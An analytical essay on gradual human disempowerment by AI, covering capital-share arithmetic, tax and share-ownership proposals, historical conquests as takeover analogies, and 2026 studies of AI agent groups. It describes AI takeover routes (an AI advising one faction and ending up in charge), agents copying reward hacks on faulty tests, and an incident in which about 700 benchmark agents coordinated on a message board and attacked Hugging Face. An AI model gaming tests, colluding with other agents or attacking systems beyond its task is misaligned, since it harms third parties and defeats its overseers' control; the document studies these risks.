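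Voters could try to use the state to protect their place in the economy, or use public opinion to control the state. *Gradual Disempowerment* explains why these defences might fail together:

1. Companies replace workers with AIs because competitors that do so are faster and cheaper. Wages, which have made up about 60 percent of American output for over a century, shrink. People lose power as customers and strikers.
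2. The state taxes AI profits and supports people with the money. It now relies on AI companies for revenue, while people rely on the state for their income.
3. The companies spend some of their growing wealth on lobbying and on winning over the public, as the tobacco industry did for decades.
4. AIs produce more of what people read and watch, and many people take advice and comfort from them. Ideas that AIs spread easily gain ground, even if they are bad for people, and leaving decisions to AIs comes to seem normal.
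5. Governments automate their armies and offices to save money and keep up with other states. Protests and refusals to obey lose their force.
6. Companies and ministries meet less resistance and replace more people, which starts the cycle again.

This can happen even if no AI wants power. In the second step, redistribution restores people's incomes but also gives the state power over them that it didn't have when they earned their own living.

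Nobody has measured how strong these links are, and the evidence from rentier states is mixed. Norway earns a lot from oil and is still a democracy, perhaps because it was a democracy long before it found oil. Strong institutions may therefore outlast the conditions that produced them, although Norway still needs its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. The argument also depends on AI improving until people are hardly needed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stalled while companies still needed many human workers, the cycle would slow at its first step.

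### How fast the human share could shrink

Humans could gradually lose ownership even if the state protected all their property rights. Beren Millidge, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite on this point, compares humans to the landowning aristocrats who dominated Europe before the Industrial Revolution and declined during it. He thinks, for several reasons, that owners have trouble keeping up with a fast-changing economy.

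Most of the growth comes from new kinds of assets. An investor can buy an index fund, which holds a little of every large listed company, but no fund holds every start-up. Investors also can't tell exactly what a new venture is worth, so the people or AIs who run it keep some of the gains. If the original owners' share falls by 1 percent with each generation of new businesses, it halves after 69 generations. At 10 percent, it falls below half after seven. Managers also know far more about a company than its shareholders do, so AIs that manage companies could control most of them well before owning them.

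A simple calculation shows how much depends on growth rates. Humans start with 99 units of capital and AIs with 1. Human capital grows by 25 percent a year after people have paid for what they consume, and AI capital grows by some higher rate g. The two are level after t years, where:

t = ln 99 / ln((1 + g) / 1.25)

If g is 30 percent, they are level after about 117 years. If g is 60 percent, it takes about 19.

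| Years | Human share if AI capital grows 30% a year | Human share if AI capital grows 60% a year | Human capital compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 89% | 9 times |
| 20 | 98% | 42% | 87 times |
| 30 | 97% | 6% | 808 times |

The 117-year figure has little practical meaning, because human capital would have grown about 200 billion times by then, and physical limits would probably have ended such growth long before. A gap of five percentage points is therefore not very threatening if humans start so far ahead, but a gap of 35 points would end human dominance within a generation.

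Human spending alone could cause the smaller gap. If both sides earn 30 percent a year and AIs reinvest everything, humans who consume a sixth of their returns see their wealth grow by only 25 percent. If humans spent all their dividends, AIs whose wealth grew at 30 percent would catch up in less than 18 years. People who want to remain the dominant owners can't run down their savings as ordinary pensioners do.

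AIs may also be more willing to save than humans. In an interview with the economists Philip Trammell and Alex Imas, Patel suggested that competition would favour firms and agents that want to grow, so their preferences would increasingly shape what the economy produces. Trammell agreed that whoever always wants to accumulate more capital will eventually own most of it. Those owners could include some very rich humans as well as AIs.

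Millidge also needs to explain how AIs would first acquire property, since they can't legally own it today. They might earn wages if the law gave them property rights, or control companies that humans own on paper. But AIs would compete with each other for work, which could push their wages down to little more than the cost of running them. If people kept AIs loyal, humans could hold on to nearly everything, because the AIs running companies and doing the work would all be trying to make the human owners richer. Millidge's argument is therefore strongest if people fail to align AIs or deliberately let some of them work for themselves.

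A tax could stop the decline. If humans and AIs each owned half of all capital, keeping the shares equal would take a yearly transfer to humans of about 2 percent of AI capital in the slower case and about 11 percent in the faster one. AIs that grow so quickly could bear these rates, but a government would have to be able to collect the tax.

### When a smaller share becomes a problem

Humans' income can rise while their share shrinks, because the economy can grow faster than the share falls. In the faster case, humans own only 6 percent of all capital after 30 years, but that is about 800 times as much capital as they started with. They could buy far more medicine, clothing and entertainment, as long as AIs kept making these things cheaply.

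Land is different because nobody can make much more of it. If humans and AIs bid for land in proportion to their wealth, a group with 6 percent of the wealth can afford about 6 percent of the land, however rich it is in other ways. Energy could become scarce too if AIs want all they can get. Food needs both land and energy, so it could become more expensive while virtual worlds and software became almost free. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford necessities in a booming economy.

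People who own land wouldn't have to bid for it, and would gain from higher prices. Tenants and anyone who sold early would suffer first. Prices may also take a long time to rise. Natural resources currently earn only about 5 percent of global income, according to Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). They expect that share to rise towards 100 percent only when robot factories and solar panels have filled the world.

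Influence over the government also depends on relative wealth. If AI companies can outspend everybody else on lobbying and persuasion, people's higher incomes may not help them defend those incomes. Human owners could then lose their political influence while the economy is booming, and lose their income later.

Matthew Barnett thinks many people worry too much about relative decline. Aristocrats lost their rank, he argues, but many kept their wealth or grew richer, and industrial society gave them things no medieval lord could buy. He distinguishes peaceful disempowerment from violent disempowerment, where AIs kill people or take what they own. Every individual today is far weaker than the rest of society combined, yet the law protects most of us. He also thinks advanced AIs could deserve freedom and influence for their own sake, as children do when they grow up.

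The comparison leaves out why industrial society was good for the aristocrats. The people who overtook them were human, so they wanted the same medicine, food and transport. Producers in an AI economy might have little reason to make such things once humans were a small share of their customers. Aristocrats could also become industrialists, whereas humans in this scenario have no useful work to move into. Finally, the aristocrats who did well lived in countries that didn't confiscate their estates. Barnett could reply that AI economies might have better laws, but his argument would then depend on the legal protection that *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts will erode.

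His moral argument is that a future run by contented AIs might be good even if humans had little influence over it, but its being good wouldn't give humans a stake.

### Taxing capital

Human ownership of 99 percent would also mean very little to most people. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in listed companies. In 2022, 42 percent of Americans owned no shares. The poorer half of the population has about half of its wealth in housing, and an ordinary house in a place like Kansas City would be of little use in an AI economy.

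Their essay revives the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality keeps growing unless taxes or disasters interrupt it. They think he was wrong about the past, because returns fell and wages rose when the rich accumulated capital, just as a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. If robots could use the extra hammers, this effect would no longer limit inequality, and the people who started out richest and saved the most would end up with almost everything.

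Trammell and Patel therefore recommend a steep, progressive global tax on capital, with particularly high taxes on large inheritances and subsidies for small ones. They also consider requiring rich people to spend a minimum share of their wealth and stopping poorer people from spending too much of theirs. Land can't be moved abroad to avoid a tax, but taxes on natural resources can't raise more than those resources earn, which is the same 5 percent.

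International agreement is the hardest part. An investor with equal capital in two countries might respond to a tax rise in one by sending all new investment to the other. The low-tax country would then have twice as much of that capital as the high-tax one after around a decade if returns were 5 percent, but in less than a year if they were 100 percent. A tax haven with robot factories could soon become too powerful for other countries to punish.

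In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht doubts both the prediction and the remedy. He argues that labour's share of income falls to zero only if machines become perfect substitutes for workers or if capital keeps accumulating forever. Rapid progress makes endless accumulation harder because it makes equipment obsolete. If machines lose 30 percent of their value each year and savers want a 3 percent return, capital has to produce at least 33 percent of its value a year, however much of it already exists.

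Albrecht also argues that workers would end up paying a capital tax. If savers insist on earning 4 percent after tax, a 50 percent tax means an investment has to earn 8 percent before tax. Projects that would earn less don't get built, and workers with fewer machines produce less and earn less. A global tax stops capital from moving abroad, but people can still respond by saving less.

This is a good reason to be careful with capital taxes while most people live on wages. It matters much less once wages are negligible, because the tax can hardly reduce them further. The main drawback is then slower growth, which Trammell and Patel accept. If wages never become negligible, people keep some of the economic power that the tax was supposed to replace.

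Some economists prefer to tax consumption, which doesn't discourage saving. Trammell and Patel later added that in a simple model of an automated economy, a flat consumption tax would avoid inefficiency if the revenue were paid out equally to everyone. Such a tax could reduce inequality among humans, but it's badly suited to protecting them from AIs that save. *Dos Capital*, a critical response to their essay, points out that AIs don't consume in the usual sense. In the calculation above, an AI that reinvested everything would pay no tax, so all of the revenue would come from people.

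Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* asks whether it matters who owns the robots if everyone's material needs are met. It might not, as long as the owners keep meeting those needs. The article also predicts that people will keep paying for things made by other humans. Some evidence for this comes from an experiment by Imas, in which people paid much more for a unique art print if a person had made it than if an AI had. Much of that premium disappeared when there were 500 copies.

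Such tastes could preserve jobs, but probably not the human share. People would spend some of their wages on goods from automated factories, and Patel noted that machines wouldn't spend that money on human baristas. Unless people also earned enough from capital, money would keep leaving the human part of the economy.

The most basic objection to *Capital in the 22nd Century* is that it assumes humans will own the capital and govern the state. Kulveit expects AIs to end up with nearly all the capital. *Dos Capital* agrees that ownership and control are the main problems. The ideal tax rate doesn't matter if people can't enforce the tax, and *Dos Capital* notes that a very small one would make everyone rich if they still could.

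### Giving people shares

Governments could also give people ownership directly. Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control over capital they give to citizens:

- **Universal basic income:** the government pays everyone cash, and citizens influence companies only by voting for the politicians who regulate them.
- **Public wealth funds:** the government owns shares and distributes the dividends, as Alaska does, or spends them on public services, as Norway does. It can also vote as a shareholder.
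- **Universal basic capital:** everyone owns shares personally and receives the dividends wherever the company moves.
- **Universal basic capital with kill switches:** people also get devices that let them direct, shut down or even destroy some of the machines they own.

Imas worries that people who depended on a basic income would be at the mercy of whoever was in power. Shares would give them property rights, but the government would have to choose which shares to hand out, and a leading AI company could go bankrupt while an obscure robotics firm took over the market. Trammell suggests that a government could raise a broad tax and buy shares for everyone instead of seizing whichever company is famous. Buying shares in many companies would reduce the risk of choosing ones that fail, but it wouldn't solve Millidge's problem that much of the growth may happen in companies whose shares the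 public can't buy.

Shares also work only if people keep them. A household that sells its shares or spends every dividend soon falls behind, so governments might have to restrict sales or require some reinvestment. That would reduce what people could spend now, and voters might not accept it.

### What would outlast an indifferent state

If a government no longer needs its citizens' work, taxes or military service, and has lost its reasons to care what they want, it won't make much effort on their behalf, even if it isn't hostile to them.

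| Proposal | What people have | What happens if the state stops caring |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income or free services | A promise in the next budget | It ends when the government needs the money for something else |
| Capital tax | A law that officials have to enforce | It fades as owners find ways around it |
| Public wealth fund | A claim on assets the state controls | The fund survives, but the state can keep the dividends |
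| Universal share ownership | Shares in their own names | It lasts while courts protect shareholders in general |
| Shares with kill switches | Shares and physical control of some machines | It lasts until somebody removes or bypasses the switches |

Personal shares have the best chance among the conventional proposals. A government that ignored ordinary people might still run honest courts and share registers because large investors needed them, and small investors would benefit from the same rules. This is a version of Guive Assadi's argument that property protects each owner because it protects the others. But large shareholders could still change the voting rules, or issue themselves new shares cheaply so that everyone else's stake shrank. People with little money and no political influence would struggle to stop them.

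A wealth fund is more exposed because the government could spend the dividends on data centres or weapons instead of pensions, without having to take anything from anyone. A fund run by independent trustees would be safer, provided the government couldn't replace them.

Kill switches depend least on goodwill, because they would let people shut down production, much as workers do when they strike. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea might sound cartoonish and that bad designs could be extremely dangerous. An AI economy could also build new machines without switches, so the threat would weaken as the old machines became a smaller part of production.

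Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people may also be able to cause enough destruction to demand a say. Their example is engineered viruses, which AI could put within reach. Kulveit answers that biological weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. A government might also respond to such a threat by wanting fewer people or controlling them more tightly. Kill switches at least threaten the machines, but they would give a government the same reason to disarm its citizens.

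The proposals that could outlast an indifferent state therefore have to be in place before it becomes indifferent. Imas points out that shares would do little for people who lost their jobs within six months, so governments might well begin with cash payments. Cash alone could keep voters satisfied for years, and by the time voters wanted something more secure, they might have little bargaining power left.

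## Historical cases of stronger and weaker parties

Assadi and Kokotajlo both use history to predict how AIs would treat humans, but reach nearly opposite conclusions. Assadi thinks that conquerors rarely take everything and usually end up worse off when they do, which would support his view that property is a convention that protects every owner. Kokotajlo thinks the past shows that a small force needs little strength to take over a much larger society.

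### Confiscation in Soviet Russia

Assadi's main example of ruinous confiscation is War Communism, the economic policy in Russia from 1918 to 1921. The Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, banned most private trade and took grain from peasants. Lenin reportedly expected Russia to become the greatest state in the world within six months. Assadi told Filan that industrial output instead fell by 80 percent, and that Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 percent of their people.

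Economic historians agree that the collapse of Russia's economy was enormous. According to Harrison and Markevich (2012), in *Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922*, average income had fallen to 77 percent of its 1913 level by 1917, after three years of world war. It then fell to 47 percent in 1918 and 37 percent in 1921. Between 1917 and 1921, the output of large-scale industry fell from 73 to 16 percent of its pre-war level, and more than five million people may have died of hunger and disease.

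Harrison and Markevich think that confiscation and rule by decree were probably the first cause of the fall in Russia's output, though civil war, the loss of Ukraine's grain and bad weather also contributed. They point out that output fell fastest in 1918, before the heaviest fighting, and mostly in the industries that the state nationalised early. By 1919 peasants were sowing 12 percent less land in provinces that saw no fighting, compared with 20 percent less in those that did. They had little reason to grow food that officials would take for almost nothing.

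The Bolsheviks kept power even though most of the economy collapsed. Harrison and Markevich attribute their victory in the civil war more to their enemies' weaknesses than to their own strength. The wealth they took from the middle class added little to the budget. Even so, they gave up War Communism only when sailors at Kronstadt and peasants in Tambov threatened another civil war, and Stalin went back to confiscating grain a few years later. Economic ruin may not deter a ruler who cares more about control than about output.

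The Bolsheviks eventually let peasants sell their surplus again, because the cities needed food and the peasants could withhold it. But they kept the large factories, whose former owners had mostly fled. If AIs did all the work, humans would be more like the factory owners than the peasants. The Bolsheviks robbed both groups at once, so the economic collapse that followed doesn't show how much they would have been hurt by robbing only people who produced nothing.

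### India and the Mongol conquest of China

Assadi also argues that conquerors often leave a lot of property alone. Some Indian royal families kept their lands throughout British rule, and he says the rulers of Hyderabad lost theirs only in 1948, after the British had left. The British had stronger armies but far too few people to govern India alone. At first they shared no legal system with the princes, but they made treaties with many princes and ruled partly through them. Britain gained tax revenue and political control without seizing every estate.

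The princes' good fortune is weak evidence of how ordinary Indians fared under British taxes. It also ended soon after a new government that didn't need them took over.

Assadi told Filan a similar story about the Mongols, who planned to kill the Chinese they had conquered and turn their farms into pasture. An adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the farmers instead. The Mongols faced the same choice as the AI in Thompson's model, between one big theft and yearly taxes. The argument worked because the farmers' taxes were worth more than the pasture, and it would have failed if the land had been worth more without the farmers.

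### The Cherokees

The Cherokees had gone a long way towards joining the economic and legal system of their stronger neighbour. By the late 1820s they had a written language, a newspaper and a constitution modelled on that of the United States, as *Cherokee Removal* describes. *Evidence of Surplus Production in the Cherokee Nation Prior to Removal* (Wishart 1995) found that most households grew more food than they needed.

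About 16,000 Cherokees lived in the Southeast, in a country of roughly 13 million people. They had treaties with the federal government, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. The federal government still expelled them to what is now Oklahoma. Under an 1835 treaty, it paid $5 million for about 7.9 million acres, or 63 cents an acre.

The Cherokees' success may have made things worse for them. *Cherokee Removal* explains that settlers and politicians became more determined to expel the Cherokees once the tribe looked likely to stay for good, particularly in Georgia, where prospectors found gold on Cherokee land in 1829.

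Assadi replies that the United States acted against its own interests. Thomas Jefferson had wanted the tribes to take up modern farming, which would need perhaps a tenth of their land, and to sell the rest, partly under force. Andrew Jackson abandoned this policy, and Assadi blames racism and the government's failure to keep settlers out. Other tribes then had good reason to distrust American promises, and Assadi thinks this made later wars more costly.

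Jefferson's plan isn't very reassuring either because, as Filan pointed out, it still involved taking a lot of land. Assadi agreed that taking it was probably rational, though he didn't claim it was just. If AIs treated humans as Jefferson meant to treat the tribes, humans might keep a tenth of what they own.

Indian removal was expensive. *The price of Cherokee removal* (Gregg and Wishart, 2012) estimates that American taxpayers bore about 44 percent of the total social cost of Cherokee removal. The Cherokees' largest loss was land they were not paid for. *'Unworthy Republic' Takes an Unflinching Look at Indian Removal in the 1830s*, a review of Claudio Saunt's history of the policy, reports that the government budgeted $500,000 to remove all the tribes and spent about $75 million.

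But the people who gained didn't always bear the losses. Saunt's *Unworthy republic* describes a policy that Congress passed by a very narrow margin, with the help of southern slave owners and money from Wall Street. The stronger side can therefore adopt a policy that leaves it worse off overall if those who profit have enough influence. The same could happen among AIs if a few gained from robbing humans and the rest bore the losses.

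The dispossession of Indigenous nations in the United States casts doubt on the idea that robbing one group makes everybody else feel unsafe. Carlos, Feir and Redish, in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy*, show that settlers' property rights grew stronger while the government increasingly disregarded those of Indigenous nations. Settlers could trust their own land titles because they knew they weren't in the group being robbed. Similarly, AIs that robbed humans for being human might still feel that their own property was safe.

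Assadi's essay alludes to Martin Niemöller, a German pastor who supported Hitler at first and turned against the regime when it began to target members of his own congregation. Niemöller learned that an attack on other people's rights could threaten his own, but too late to help the regime's first victims.

### Tasmania

Assadi considers the colonisation of Tasmania the most plausible case of total expropriation that made sense for the taker. By his account, rising seas cut the island off about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost many technologies, possibly including the ability to make fire, though scholars dispute this. When Europeans arrived around 1800, the gap in power was enormous and the two sides shared no legal system. They killed each other in scattered fighting until few Tasmanians remained. The colonists moved the survivors to a penal settlement, where most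 died. As far as Assadi's account shows, the colonists lost little by taking the land.

Assadi says negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. This seems too strong, since George Augustus Robinson, an agent of the colonial government, persuaded many of the survivors to leave in the early 1830s. The Tasmanians also didn't die out completely, and some people today descend from Tasmanian women and European seal hunters. If the two sides could talk, talking was not enough to save the Tasmanians from settlers who wanted their land more than their labor. This weakens the reply that AIs would trade with humans because humans, unlike ants, can talk.

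### The Spanish and Portuguese conquests

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo focuses more on how the weaker side loses control in the first place. He describes three conquests from the early sixteenth century.

| Leader | European force | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | About 500 men in 1519 | The Aztec empire, with several million people | Captured the capital in 1521 |
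| Francisco Pizarro | 168 soldiers in 1532 | The Inca empire, which was larger still | Ruled through puppets, with full Spanish control by 1572 |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | Usually about a thousand men | Ports and states around the Indian Ocean | Controlled strategic ports by 1513 |

Kokotajlo argues that an AI could take over without being stronger than the rest of the world combined. Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso were not close to that strong. They had better weapons or ships, but their opponents could still kill them, and some of Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo thinks experience mattered too, because Europeans had spent decades conquering unfamiliar places and knew when they could get away with breaking a promise. For example, Pizarro said he came in peace, then took the Inca emperor hostage at their first meeting.

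Local allies did most of the fighting in Mexico. At the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 warriors from peoples who resented Aztec rule or had changed sides. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as persuading people to obey, with each victory bringing more allies for the next battle. An AI might likewise start as the adviser to one human faction, help it win, and end up in charge of it.

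The conquerors weren't united either. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that came to arrest him, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war among themselves. Their opponents failed to take advantage of these divisions. Rivalry between AIs therefore wouldn't guarantee human safety, even if each looked for human allies.

Matthew Barnett objected that disease was mostly responsible for the conquests, since smallpox and other illnesses killed a huge share of the population and threw both empires into chaos. Kokotajlo at first conceded that such conquests might require a period of disruption, but withdrew the concession after reading three histories of the period. He points out that Afonso succeeded without a plague or a civil war. However, Afonso had better ships and was trying to hold ports, which is much easier than ruling an empire, so his success doesn't show that Cortés could have won without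 smallpox.

Kokotajlo estimates that six to twelve other small expeditions failed because they wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Much of the evidence comes from the conquerors, who had reasons to make their conduct look good. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish writers presented a campaign of exploitation as a just war.

After winning, the Spanish broke their treaties and took control of their allies as well as their enemies. The people of Tlaxcala, who had sheltered Cortés after an early defeat, lost their independence but kept some of their land, and readers of Kokotajlo's talk say they were treated better than other groups. Assadi notes that the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles because this made the country easier to rule. The Spanish no longer needed allies against the Aztecs, but they needed local elites to collect tribute and organise forced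 labour. People who helped an AI take power could expect similar favours only if the AI still had work for them.

### Aristocrats and horses

Europe's landowners lost their economic dominance without being conquered. In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, Millidge estimates that this took one or two centuries from the start of the Industrial Revolution. British records of wealth at death suggest that the richest landowners kept their dominance for much of that time.

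*Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) covers all the available records for hereditary peers, who hold inherited noble titles. Their average wealth didn't fall during the farming depression of the late nineteenth century, either in absolute terms or relative to other people's, and serious decline began only with the Second World War. Bond and Morton (2024), in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, date the start of the decline to after the First World War and find no link between the decline and the price of farmland. The Conversation's *The British aristocracy* reports that the average peer's wealth fell from more than £20 million in the early twentieth century to about £5 million, in today's money. It has since returned to Victorian levels after inflation, but not relative to other people's wealth.

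The 2022 study attributes the old landowners' loss of advantage mainly to politics and taxes after the war, because peers from business families eventually lost theirs too. Industrialisation alone had not ruined the landowners while the state still protected them. This fits the worry that human owners would be in most danger once governments stopped needing citizens.

Hereditary peers, though, are a small and unusually lucky group. Commenters on Millidge's essay mention the French royal family and China's Qing dynasty, which revolutions overthrew. Eighteenth-century Europe had perhaps three or four million nobles, and most of their descendants don't live on rents. The British records also start in 1858, when the Industrial Revolution was well under way, and leave out wealth that families held in trusts.

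Horses did much worse when engines replaced them. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. Horses owned nothing, so they couldn't live on savings or rents when people stopped needing their work, and their owners bred fewer of them. People keep many of the remaining horses because they enjoy riding or racing them, which gives the horses value without making them necessary to the economy.

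### Which groups survived

The table compares the cases on three features that might protect a weaker group. The entries are rough judgements, especially for groups whose members had very different experiences.

| Weaker group | Did the stronger side need its work? | Could it still resist? | Did the stronger side need the law that protected it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian factory owners and landlords | A little | For a few years | No | Lost nearly everything |
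| Russian peasants | Yes | Yes | No | Many starved, but the rest regained the right to sell crops |
| Indian princes | Yes, as local rulers | Somewhat | Partly | Some kept their lands until the British left |
| Tlaxcalans and Aztec nobles | Yes | Somewhat | Partly | Kept some land and rank but lost independence |
| Cherokees | No | Barely | No | Lost their homeland but survived as a nation |
| Tasmanians | No | Briefly | No | Nearly all died |
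| British peers | No | Yes, through politics | Yes | Lost influence but stayed rich |
| Horses | No | No | No | Numbers fell by almost 90 percent |

In these cases, survival tracked usefulness more closely than any other factor. Every group whose work the stronger side clearly needed kept something, while most of the others lost nearly everything. But usefulness didn't guarantee decent treatment. Russian peasants starved while the state depended on their grain, and the Spanish forced the people they conquered to work. The group also had to be useful to whoever held power. The Cherokees were productive farmers, but settlers wanted their land, and other people could farm it.

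Resistance helped the weaker side most when the stronger side needed something from it. Russian peasants could stop growing food, which hurt the government more than a lost battle might have. Manco Inca, a puppet ruler who rebelled against the Spanish, wiped out four columns of their reinforcements but couldn't retake his capital.

The British peers are an exception and the best precedent for humans who hope to live as owners, because they kept great wealth for generations while doing little that the industrial economy needed. Factory owners and banks relied on the same property law, so cancelling the peers' ownership of land would have put their own wealth at risk. Many rich businessmen also wanted to join the aristocracy, and governments gave them peerages. AIs would have no obvious equivalent of that ambition.

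Sharing a legal system was not enough to protect the weaker party. Russian factory owners lived under the same law as the people who expropriated them, and the Cherokees had treaties and a favourable court ruling. In both cases the stronger side could change or ignore the rules that protected the weaker one. Assadi expects AIs to respect human property if they develop gradually within our legal system, but the peers' experience suggests that this also depends on AIs being unable to easily separate the law that protects humans from the law that protects AIs.

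### Why these cases prove little about AI

Eight groups are too few to establish a rule, and people with a view to defend chose most of them. Kokotajlo says he isn't a historian, and he found Afonso by looking for a third example to fit the first two. Assadi chose cases that support the opposite conclusion. Successful conquests are also more famous than failed ones, and families that are still rich are easier to notice than those that lost everything.

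Nearly all the cases involve humans on both sides, and the winners usually wanted the losers' labour. History is therefore probably too encouraging a guide to a world in which AIs need no human workers. The closest precedents for that world are the Cherokees, the Tasmanians, the peers and the horses, and only the peers did well.

History could also make humans' prospects look worse than they are. Assadi argues that wars of extermination have usually involved irrational ideologies, such as Nazism, which AIs may not share. Yet by his own account, the settlers in Tasmania didn't need an irrational motive to take everything. Hanson points out that horses didn't build humans. None of the other weaker groups here built the stronger side either, so these cases can't show how much it helps to have done so.

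## Experiments and incidents with groups of AI agents

AIs' behaviour gives more direct evidence than human history does of whether they would side with one another. In 2026 researchers watched groups of AI agents trade, hold elections, choose partners and copy each other's cheating. That July, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked another company together, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately and nobody had told them to attack anyone.

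### Trade and elections among six agents

For *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) built small artificial worlds to see whether agents would trade without instructions on how to treat each other. Each world ran for up to 25 days with six copies of one model, either a GPT or a DeepSeek model. Every agent started with 38 units of energy and lost 3 a day, plus a little for each call to the model. An agent that ran out was permanently removed, so one that gained no energy lasted less than 13 days. The only way to create energy was to solve one of three cybersecurity puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. Agents could also send messages, vote, and give energy away.

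The agents made 86 transfers, some of them loans, in 10 of the 12 main worlds. On 34 occasions the recipient had too little energy to cover the next day's charge, and 30 of those recipients survived it. In half of the worlds, the agents elected one agent to hand out the work. Candidates promised access to the puzzles and sometimes traded it for votes. The winners gave themselves much more of the work than office-holders got when a computer assigned it at random.

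In four worlds, Zhang and Shang then made energy a number on a screen that had no effect on survival. Transfers fell to 1, from 41 in the matching worlds where energy affected survival, but the agents kept fighting over who controlled the work. They held 89 contested elections, and they made 36 promises of access to puzzles and kept nine. In a single world with no puzzles, the agents exchanged 83 messages and gave each other nothing.

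These agents invented loans and political deals by themselves, and they helped one another when survival depended on it. But the average transfer was worth about half a day's upkeep, so the worlds don't show whether an agent would give up anything important for another. The agents also left many promises unfulfilled, which suggests they hadn't solved the commitment problem. No world mixed models from different developers or included humans whom the agents could help or exclude.

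Letting agents choose their partners tests coalition-building more directly. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran 2,400 trials in which agents based on GPT-4, Claude-3 and Llama-3 sorted themselves into groups. A group's value rose with the ability of its best member in each skill, such as maths or logic, and was reduced by a coordination cost that grew quickly with the group's size. Members shared this value equally. A grouping counted as stable if no agent would rather move to another group or work alone.

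With an ordinary prompt, 41.8 percent of the agents' groupings were stable, meaning the groups would last. This rose to 58.4 percent when the agents reasoned step by step, and to 73.2 percent when a special prompt led them through comparing the groups. GPT-4 chose almost at random between groups whose values differed by less than about 0.15, and many of the choices involved smaller differences than that.

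However, a grouping can be stable even if every agent is alone. In a three-agent example from Guo and colleagues, two agents who team up get 0.10 each, and all three together get 0.02 each. By the same formula, an agent alone would get about 0.3, so the only stable outcome is for all three to stay alone. The 73.2 percent measures how consistently agents choose, not how willing they are to unite. GPT-4 and its contemporaries are also far weaker than the agents companies use today.

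### Cheating that spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied much newer models and far more agents. He ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about 80 percent of them copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code just to satisfy the test, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. In most experiments, the agents could also read a record of their teammates' submissions. The table gives the main results for gpt-5.6-luna.

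| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, with only honest work in the record | 4% |
| In a team, with a teammate's accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| After an AI reviewer had judged a teammate's cheat, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| On a new problem, after an accepted cheat on the previous one | 70% |
| On a new problem, after an empty record on the previous one | 32% |
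| In a network of 256 agents, with a cheating neighbour | 44% |
| In the same networks, with no cheating neighbour | 2% |

Agents copied a cheat partly because the system had accepted it, which looked like permission. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. Even among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading only that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. The record also showed agents how to cheat, which may be why many copied a cheat that the system had rejected.

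The agents imitated the cheater but did not form an alliance. No agent gained from another's cheating or promised anything in return, and a message from the cheater recommending the method made no difference. But imitation could make a conspiracy easier to start. AIs that treat each other's behaviour as permission might all break a rule without first agreeing to, leaving no negotiations for a human to discover.

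Honest agents could limit the spread of cheating if they spoke up early. In one experiment, each agent saw the work of six teammates, one of whom had cheated. With no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated too. After one honest teammate pointed out the faulty test and the rule, 12 did, and after two warnings only 2 did. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning. This gives some support to Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's hope that a minority of well-behaved AIs could protect people, if the minority acts before bad behaviour is rewarded.

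The models also differed widely. An accepted cheat raised the cheating rate of another OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-terra, from 17 to 58 percent, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A group of AIs from several developers might therefore split where a group of copies wouldn't. But relying on one company's models would be risky, because in a separate study Vaid mentions, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

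All of his experiments used programming problems, and in most of them he planted the first cheat himself. The effect also varied with the problem. All 3,055 agents in the large networks followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could exploit security flaws. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone.

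METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of the agents contacted each other through an improvised message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

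The board began when one agent concluded that its task was impossible and asked whether anyone had an idea. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Impossible tasks seem to have been a large part of the problem. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22 percent) of the 898 tasks in the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

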